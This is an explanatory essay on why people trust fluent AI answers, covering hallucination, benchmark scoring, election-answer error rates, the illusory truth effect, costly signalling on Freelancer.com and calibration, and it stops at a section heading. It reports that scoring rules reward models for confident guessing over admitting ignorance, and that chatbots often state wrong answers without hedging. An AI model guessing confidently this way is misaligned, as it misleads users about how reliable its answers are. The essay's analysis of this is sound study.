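# Human credulity toward fluent AI answers, and the critical judgement that checks them

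## Why fluent AI answers can be wrong, and when checking is worth it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots on these models, and people ask them things they once asked a search engine, a librarian or a colleague. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer voters, cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Chatbots answer within seconds in clean, confident prose. Most of their answers are right, but the wrong ones are usually just as well written.

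Researchers call it a *hallucination* when a model presents a false or invented statement as fact. Smooth, polished writing can be false, but readers have long taken this fluency as a sign of knowledge because it used to be hard to fake.

*Reliance* means acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own. People reasonably rely on maps, pharmacists and thermometers every day. *Checking* means comparing an answer with evidence that does not depend on it. For example, a person can check a voter registration deadline on the election office's website, but rereading the chatbot's paragraph and finding it convincing does not count as checking. *Overreliance* means relying on a wrong answer that one could have rejected with reasonable effort. Someone who trusts a wrong answer that nobody could have caught without unreasonable effort has had bad luck rather than overrelied. *Credulity* is a disposition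 to believe more readily than the available evidence about the source and the claim warrants, and people can overrely occasionally without being credulous.

### How a model writes a sentence

The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one, usually from among the most likely. Then it adds that token to the text and starts again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Adam Kalai was born on" (Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI), the probability spreads over many dates, but the program may still pick one and produce a sentence as grammatical as the one about Paris.

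Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers until the model assigns high probability to the sentences in a very large collection of text. In post-training, they adjust the numbers further so that the model responds usefully to questions, using tasks that software can grade and ratings of the model's answers.

Pretraining teaches a model how to write far more thoroughly than it teaches facts. Every sentence in the training text provides examples of spelling, grammar and tone, but a particular person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. A model can therefore write flawlessly and still get a detail wrong in the same sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting,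 Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title. All three titles sound plausible for the field, but all are wrong. An open-source model, told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a hallucination is the system working normally, because true and false continuations come from the same probability distribution by the same procedure. They also argue that a larger model only becomes more convincing. They are right that the sampling step contains no test for truth, but there is decent evidence that something in the model tracks it. Kalai and colleagues point to studies in which a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct.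 They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of the pretrained version of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions fairly closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after post-training.

How a model works out an answer also affects whether it is right. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1 generates tokens in the same way but writes out intermediate steps, so it spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

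So a model often does contain some information about its own doubt. The puzzle is why so little of it reaches the reader.

### Why training and testing reward a confident guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, give an answer in two parts, one for each stage of training.

The part about pretraining rests on a comparison between writing and sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half false, and a model that has to sort them. Any language model can do this job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Writing only valid statements is harder than sorting, since a model that never wrote a false one would in effect have sorted every candidate already. The paper proves a lower bound on the rate of false output:

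error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the sorting threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. That leaves the sorting error. When facts follow no pattern, nobody can sort true statements from false ones without evidence about them.

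For such facts, the paper also estimates a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species so far, the next catch has about a one in five chance of being a new species. Likewise, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appear. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

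The first part of the argument covers only pretrained models, though, and the paper rejects the popular idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers from a table of facts and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Developers could in principle train a model to decline in the same way. The second part of the argument uses exams to explain why they mostly have not.

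Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses therefore tends to outscore one that has the same knowledge but declines when unsure, and developers who tune their models for benchmark scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, that response could still score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

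Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, announce it in the question, and take away t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. Someone whose chance of being right is q then scores on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The table works it out for a test-taker who is 60% sure.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
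|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | decline |

(The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where its own formula gives 3. Well-written human prose has slips in it as well.)

The mathematics of the scoring argument is sound. The causal claim that benchmark scoring makes hallucinations persist is plausible but less certain, because the paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. Newer figures give this claim some indirect support. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

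The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses on questions it does not know the answer to. In November 2026, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed on 59% of such questions, although only one other model surpassed it in factual knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Google's model on the same benchmark, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

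The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra failed to get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and admits ignorance, or does something similar, on the remaining 16. At 4.2%, it answers fewer than two wrongly. Such a large difference between two leading models suggests that developers can train away heavy guessing, as the scoring argument implies, though it doesn't show how Google did it.

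*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that it tests recall alone, without search tools or supplied documents. A chatbot that can search the web has less need to guess, but it still guesses sometimes because the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful.

### How reliable models are in late 2026

The best AI models are now very good. Models of this generation have helped to produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But they also make mistakes that a child would catch. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tried to measure how often this happens. It tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four near-identical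 versions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then set a stricter standard, under which a model passes a group only if it answers all four versions correctly on each of four tries, or sixteen correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92%, and Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, scored 74%.

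These questions are not a fair sample of what people ask. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and only groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question. People working with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right on one try, a lower score than the best models achieved. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, so someone who asks only about text will see fewer of these errors.

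The pattern of the errors matters more to a reader than the total. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. They are still hard to predict, since failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three. A reader who sees a chatbot solve one problem correctly therefore learns rather little about whether it will solve a close variant.

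Most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt, either. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model look for expressions of doubt in the failed answers, and it found them in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second AI judge found somewhat lower rates but ranked the three companies in the same order. Nobody labelled the correct answers for doubt, so we don't know whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. In 42 cases, the response worked out the right result step by step but then stated a different one at the end. Presumably nearly all of these came from the smaller models, which made most slips of this kind.

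Questions about elections are a more ordinary use of AI, and published error rates for them range from zero to more than a third. The zero comes from States United, an organisation that works on US elections. In autumn 2025, it found verifiable factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers to voters' questions and 6.9% of Google AI's. In early 2026, it found none in 402 answers about three states. It also found that ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 89% of its answers about who was running for governor, but it did not count these omissions as errors because every name listed was real.

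*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers seven AI products and uses a stricter count of errors. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained at least one wrong or outdated claim. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the finding in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that part of the test ran through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the study says the web version gave comparable results.

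Two other studies found higher figures. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes one that found nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a category that includes the omissions States United excluded. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May, when the models were older, that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

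These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions and defined "wrong" differently. For a voter, the most useful figure is probably Gardner's less quoted finding that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

An error rate also needs a point of comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search tools were never perfectly useful or neutral either. At work, the natural comparison is a competent colleague, which is a harder standard to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks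 from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

### When checking is worth the cost

Nobody can check everything. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved, and worries that people might stop checking altogether once AI is accurate enough. For some questions that would be the right thing to do. A simple rule separates them from the rest. Checking is worth it when

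p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose a small business asks a chatbot for the deadline to claim a $2,000 refund. Calling the refund office to check costs $20 in staff time and would catch four out of five errors. If the chatbot is wrong on 5% of such questions, the call prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80, so the business should call. If the chatbot is wrong on only 0.5% of them, the call prevents an average loss of $8 and isn't worth making. The call breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%. This also helps explain the phrase "at reasonable cost" in the definition of overreliance. A business that skips the call when the error rate is 0.5% has not overrelied,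 even if it loses the refund.

A very quick check is worth making almost regardless of the stakes. For example, 5.9% of the voting answers could mislead. If looking at the state's election website takes a dollar's worth of time and catches every such error, it is worth doing for anyone who values their vote at more than about $17.

The term people most often forget is d. As a check, asking the same chatbot the same question again exposes only the errors that vary between tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict standard came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and repeating the question would have confirmed those answers.

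The rule is rough. It leaves out checks that wrongly reject a good answer, and it counts only the loss to the person deciding, although others may bear some of it. Its most serious simplification is treating p as a known number. Readers never see p, so they act on an impression of it, which they form partly from how smoothly the answer reads and how sure it sounds.

Suppose the true error rate in the refund example is 5%, but the answer is so well written that it feels like 0.5%. The business skips the $20 call and loses an average of $80 to errors, so it is $60 worse off per answer. In the reverse case, where the true rate is 0.5% but the answer seems doubtful, it spends $20 to prevent an average loss of $8 and wastes $12. With these numbers, misplaced trust costs five times as much as misplaced doubt. Published error rates help a little, but they are averages over many questions, and the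 business needs to know how likely this particular answer is to be wrong. It can't judge that from the prose, because a model writes just as smoothly when the error rate is 5% as when it is 0.5%.

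## Fluent writing as a sign of knowledge

People tend to believe fluent writing for two separate reasons. First, a statement that is easy to take in feels truer than one that is hard to follow. Second, writing well used to take time and skill, so readers infer that a fluent author probably had both. Language models have undermined that inference, and readers who know this can stop making it, but the feeling may be harder to suppress.

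### Why easy reading feels true

*Processing fluency* is how easily a reader takes in a statement. Good prose, clear print and having seen the statement before all increase it. Psychologists have mostly studied the last of these, repetition.

In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked college students to rate how valid 60 statements seemed, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether they were true or false, as Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák recount in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026). Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

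Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, got a similar result without repetition. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and judged the others true at about chance level.

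*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement then gets a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In a large experiment reported in *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), the average rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. So repetition shifts belief a little but does not create it. Print colour had an even smaller effect in Reber and Schwarz's experiment, about 0.13 standard deviations.

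According to Ye and colleagues, the repetition effect persists when people earn money for accuracy, and even when they know the relevant fact. But it shrinks to 0.17 for news headlines, and to 0.10, possibly zero, when people have to judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. Other experiments suggest that the protection from this first judgement wears off after about two days.

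People have some reason to trust statements that are easy to process. Those who know someone's birthday all give the same date, while those who guess give many different ones, so a date that sounds familiar is more likely to be right, even for someone who can't remember where they heard it. Ease can also come from the content, and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people learn to use ease as a marker of truth because the two often go together. This habit fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, trivia statements kept seeming truer as the number of repetitions rose, up to 27.

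If people learn to associate ease with truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite, and to some extent they can. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained people to associate ease with falsehood. The training worked better when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. *Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency account with a theory that people believe whatever they hear and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. The fluency account doesn't require people to be so credulous, because they only have to mistake one source of ease for another.

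These experiments don't apply directly to chatbots, because they varied repetition and print colour, not the quality of the prose. A well-organised paragraph is surely easier to read than a muddled one, so good prose probably has some effect, but these studies don't show how large it is. *Processing of veracity cues* notes that there is little research on ease of reading compared with repetition. If polished prose has about as much effect as print colour, it matters little in any single judgement, but it could still change some close judgements across the very large number of answers that people read.

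Repetition may be the bigger worry. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller when a statement was repeated in different words, although only 16 of their 366 estimates tested this. If someone asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets the same wrong answer in new wording, the answer may well feel truer the second time.

### Why good writing used to be informative

A costly signal is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers care about education. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. Their guest, the economist Bo Cowgill, adds that the test must be harder for some people than for others. It works because killing a lion is feasible for the strong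 and nearly impossible for the weak. If the tribe gets guns, weak people can kill lions too, and the test no longer shows who is strong.

Writing can work in the same way. Suppose a client pays a consultant $200 extra for a well-written report, taking it as a sign of competence. Writing one takes a competent consultant $50 worth of time. An incompetent one would need $400 worth, most of it spent struggling with material they don't understand. The competent consultant writes the report and gains $150, while the incompetent one would lose $200 and so doesn't try. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, in which the two groups behave differently and nobody would gain by switching.

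Now a language model cuts the cost to $5 for everybody. Both consultants send a well-written report, so the client can no longer tell the consultants apart, a situation called a *pooling equilibrium*. The client no longer has a reason to pay extra for good writing, but the competent consultant can't stop producing it because a clumsy report would look worse than everyone else's.

Fluent writing has always been an imperfect sign of knowledge, because some experts write badly and some charlatans write well. If 80% of 100 competent authors and 20% of 100 incompetent ones write fluently, then 80 of the 100 fluent authors are competent. A reader who starts with even odds and sees a fluent page should therefore put the chance of competence at 80%. If both groups then use a language model and the shares rise to 95% and 90%, only 95 of the 185 fluent authors are competent, so fluency raises the chance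 from 50% to about 51%.

The odds that an author is competent, given a sign such as fluency, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by a ratio, which is how often competent authors show the sign divided by how often incompetent ones do. In the example, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.06. A reader who hasn't noticed the change will still believe that 80% of fluent authors are competent, when only 51% are. A reader who has noticed avoids that mistake but still can't reliably tell which authors are competent. Trusting fluent authors and distrusting clumsy ones used to be right for 160 of the 200 authors and is now right for 105, barely better than chance. Clumsy writing still counts against an author, since 10 of the 15 who remain clumsy are incompetent, but an editor or reviewer who could once set aside half the submissions for clumsy writing can now set aside less than a tenth.

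A chatbot's own answers fit the same formula, with right and wrong answers in place of competent and incompetent authors. If the model writes 99% of both its right and its wrong answers fluently, the ratio is 1, and fluency is no evidence that an answer is right. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, fluent and clumsy answers are both 95% likely to be right. Trusting a fluent answer may be reasonable because of the model's track record, but not because of its prose.

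### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence that writing lost its value as a signal comes from the market for programmers on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Any quick sign of quality beyond the price is therefore useful to them.

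In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the site's internal records, which include individual clicks. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. During that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and the site added its own AI tool that writes a proposal with one click (April 2023).

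The economists had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, grade how well each proposal fitted its job on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four were generic: relevant skills and experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also graded, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

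They then asked how much an applicant would have to cut their price to gain the same advantage that a better proposal would give, comparing applicants with similar reputations, arrival times and countries. The table gives the results for applications that employers probably looked at. "One step" is one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average proposal and one in the top sixth.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
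|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one step up in total score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| The same, tailoring criteria only | $26.92 | $15.93 |
| The same, generic criteria only | $6.58 | $3.85 |

Proposals improved, but employers gave less weight to their quality. This decline began soon after ChatGPT's release and continued after the site launched its own tool. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on the scale raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. Afterwards, they raised it by about 10%.

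The proposals had mattered because they showed effort. Before ChatGPT, the same worker scored higher when they spent longer on an application, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Reading the post and writing the proposal took only a minute and a half on average, but each extra point on the scale went with a 1.7 percentage-point higher chance of a five-star finish. By 2024 that link had vanished. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer see it in the text. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

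The proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had less reason to care about the difference.

Two details limit what this study can show about fluency. Polish was never worth much on the site: the generic criteria, which include clear English, earned a small fraction of what tailoring did. A worker can perfect one text and paste it into a hundred applications, so good English reveals little effort on any one of them. And the signal lost much of its value but not all of it, since $14.85 is still a tenth of a typical bid. (It is also a comparison over time, and the number of applicants per job more than doubled in the same period, though the timing of the decline points to AI.)

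Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would get hired if written proposals carried no information. They modelled the pre-ChatGPT market, in which more able workers find it easier to write tailored proposals, and then removed the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible traits couldn't replace proposals as a sign of ability, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers therefore chose more by price, and more able workers tended to charge more.

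Wages fell by 5% in the simulation. Workers bore the cost, while employers as a group lost nothing because the lower wages made up for weaker hires. These figures are for a hypothetical market. In the real market of 2024, employers still paid something for a good proposal. The figures also depend on estimates of ability, which the economists based on prices and effort because they couldn't test it directly.

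### When cheap writing sharpens the signal

Cheap writing doesn't have to destroy information. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the paper behind the podcast episode, argue that the outcome depends on who gains most from the tool. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of four things:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

The reader sees only the pitch's total score, with any boost from AI included, and wants to judge the writer's expertise from it. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 6 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 2.5 for the novice, the scores become 7 and 6.5, and chance can easily hide the difference. If it adds 3 points for the expert and 1 for the novice, the scores become 9 and 5, and the reader can tell the two apart more easily than before. The effect of AI therefore depends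 on whether people who know more also gain more, which is the covariance between expertise and boost.

To measure it, they ran an experiment in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. The writers pitched for jobs in data science or management consulting, or for investment in retail or education start-ups. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience in the field estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, and the researchers told them which pitches involved ChatGPT.

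ChatGPT made the pitches more sophisticated and more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. This range excludes the least favourable result. The average squared error hardly changed, and the clearer findings come from the logarithms of the errors and from how unsure the evaluators were. Overall, novices gained slightly more than experts.

Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, the pattern reversed. Experts gained more than novices, and ChatGPT reduced the evaluators' errors. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an expert who struggles with English still knows the field's terms and can use them to direct ChatGPT, while a novice with the same difficulty knows few of them. This part of the evidence is mixed, because the evaluators did not become significantly more certain, and the effect on average ratings contradicted the model's prediction. The experiment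 also used the ChatGPT of 2023. Newer AI models need less direction, which may have reduced the expert's advantage.

The design of the test also matters. On the podcast, Cowgill points out that if many people already come close to the best possible score, mainly the weaker ones have room to improve. This is true of a short cover letter. An open-ended task, such as analysing a dataset, gives an expert with AI much more room to outperform others. An employer who wants to keep written applications might therefore do better to make the task harder than to ban AI.

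### Whether readers go on trusting it

These studies show that polished or tailored text became less informative in two settings, and that readers noticed. They don't show that readers keep trusting fluent text as they always did, though writers on AI often infer this. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Galdin and Silbert on good prose becoming easier to produce, then describes users who "continue to trust fluent text as if it were costly". But the employers in Galdin and Silbert's data did roughly the opposite. Zhang and colleagues also found that readers without a display of the evidence couldn't tell fluent fabrications from the truth. This doesn't show that those readers trusted the text, because readers who distrusted everything equally would fail in the same way.

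Other evaluators adjusted as well. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators rated ChatGPT-assisted pitches higher in quality but didn't conclude that more of the writers were experts. On average, they estimated that 45% were experts, with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was half. They also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research, though no real money was involved. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The gains were mostly in standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

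All this counts against the idea that people simply believe whatever reads well. It fits better with *epistemic vigilance*, psychologists' term for the mental processes people use to assess whether to believe a speaker and a message. But vigilance doesn't restore the lost information about who is an expert. When ChatGPT had helped the writers, Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators were no more inclined to take them for experts, but they had more trouble working out which ones were.

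It's unclear how far the employers' example applies to chatbot users. The average employer in Galdin and Silbert's data posted fewer than two of these jobs in each period, so few can have learned from repeated bad hires there. More likely they had heard of ChatGPT, had used it themselves, or noticed that dozens of proposals had suddenly become eager and detailed. They also had their own money at stake and knew that every applicant wanted to impress them. Chatbot users usually see only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with, and they may never find out if it's wrong. They also aren't dealing with an applicant who has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

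## How confident AI answers seem to their readers

Answers also vary in how confident they sound. Among people this is often useful, because a colleague who says "Thursday, I think, but check" has told you that this answer needs checking. A chatbot's wording can help in the same way only if it reflects the model's uncertainty and readers give it the right weight, but each of these conditions often fails to hold.

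### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a local bridge opened. The model gives "1932" an *internal probability* of 46% and spreads the rest over other years. It then writes "The bridge opened in 1932." The sentence contains no hedge, so its *expressed confidence* is complete. The reader concludes that the chatbot is about 95% sure, which is the *attributed confidence*. But the reader owns a photograph of people crossing the bridge in 1930, so the *reader's own confidence* in the answer is close to zero.

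Saying that people are "overconfident in AI" could therefore mean that they think a chatbot is surer than it is, or that they think it is right more often than it is. In the example, these can be told apart because of the photograph. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no photograph, so their own confidence probably depends a good deal on how sure the chatbot seems.

If the chatbot had added "I'm 90% sure", that would also be expressed confidence. The number is part of the generated text and needn't match the model's internal probability. Words are vaguer than numbers. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take it to mean a higher probability when the possible illness is deafness than when it is insomnia, even if both are equally common.

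Chatbots have often left out words that express uncertainty. In a March 2025 test cited by Ulmer and colleagues, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

### Why machines seem surer than people

If an answer contains no hedge, readers have to guess how sure its author is, and they seem to guess higher for a machine than for a person. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 506 participants in total. In the first, participants decided which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Then they watched "another person" and "a robot" do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in each choice, from 0 to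 100. The researchers generated the choices and response times of both in the same way, so on average only the agents' labels and pictures differed.

The table shows the average ratings in the five experiments that compared a person with a machine.

| Task | Machine | Person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, human-like speed | 54.2 | 45.7 | +8.5 |
| Finding the pattern, fast and regular | 64.2 | 52.1 | +12.1 |
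| The same, with a "computer algorithm" and no pictures of the agents | 56.8 | 48.0 | +8.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 | +4.0 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

Observers gave higher ratings to fast choices than to slow ones and, in most of the tasks, to correct choices than to wrong ones. The machine's advantage shrank as the observers watched, but it didn't disappear.

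For emotions, ratings of the algorithm and the person did not differ overall, but people gave higher ratings to whichever they watched second. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing human mistakes made the algorithm look better. But ratings also rose during the experiment, so the second may have been rated higher for that reason alone.

The machine's advantage may arise because people expect machines to be good at spotting patterns and less good at reading faces. To test whether such beliefs matter, Colombatto and Fleming showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and told them after each choice whether it was correct. They then made both algorithms equally accurate and stopped the feedback. People still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. Beliefs about ability therefore affect how confident a machine seems, but they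 may not explain the whole effect. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap of under 4 points, less than half the gap produced by the label "robot". The researchers think a general tendency to see AI as confident also contributes.

In another experiment, people made a choice, saw what a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then switch. They disagreed with the advice in 36% of cases and switched in 30% of those. The paper reports that the odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm. The size of this effect is doubtful, because the averages in the paper appear to correspond to switching rates of 87% for the algorithm and 61% for the person, which can't produce an overall rate of 30%. The experiment also didn't measure how confident the advisers seemed, so it doesn't show that apparent confidence made the algorithm more persuasive.

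These machines were robots or algorithms that picked one of a few options, mostly in a visual task. Unlike chatbots, they wrote nothing. A chatbot's prose gives readers much more information to judge by, so they might rely less on their beliefs about machines in general. But if the prose reads the same whether the answer is right or wrong, those beliefs may be the best guide they have.

### Calibration and discrimination

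Judging how far to trust a set of answers takes two separate abilities. *Calibration* is the ability to match confidence to how often the answers are right. If a calibrated reader is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. *Discrimination* is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same ten answers from a chatbot, of which six are right and four are wrong.

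| | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 95% | 85% |

Ana is 60% sure of each answer and 60% of them are right, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which answers are right. Ben is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, so his discrimination is perfect. But he is 91% sure on average, so he expects about nine of the ten answers to be right when only six are.

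Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers according to confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. Ana's average gap is 0, and Ben's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 85 = 37 percentage points. Researchers measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ana scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, and Ben scores 100%.

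Both abilities affect which answers people check. If acting on a wrong answer costs $100 and a $20 check always catches the error, checking is worth it whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. Ana puts that chance at 40% for every answer, so she checks all ten and spends $200. Ben never puts it above 15%, so he checks nothing and loses $400 on the four wrong answers. Someone with both abilities would check only those four and spend $80.

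Ben's problem is easier to fix. If he learns that this chatbot gets four in ten answers wrong, he can check the four in every ten that he trusts least. Ana already knows the error rate, but she can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### What readers learn from an explanation

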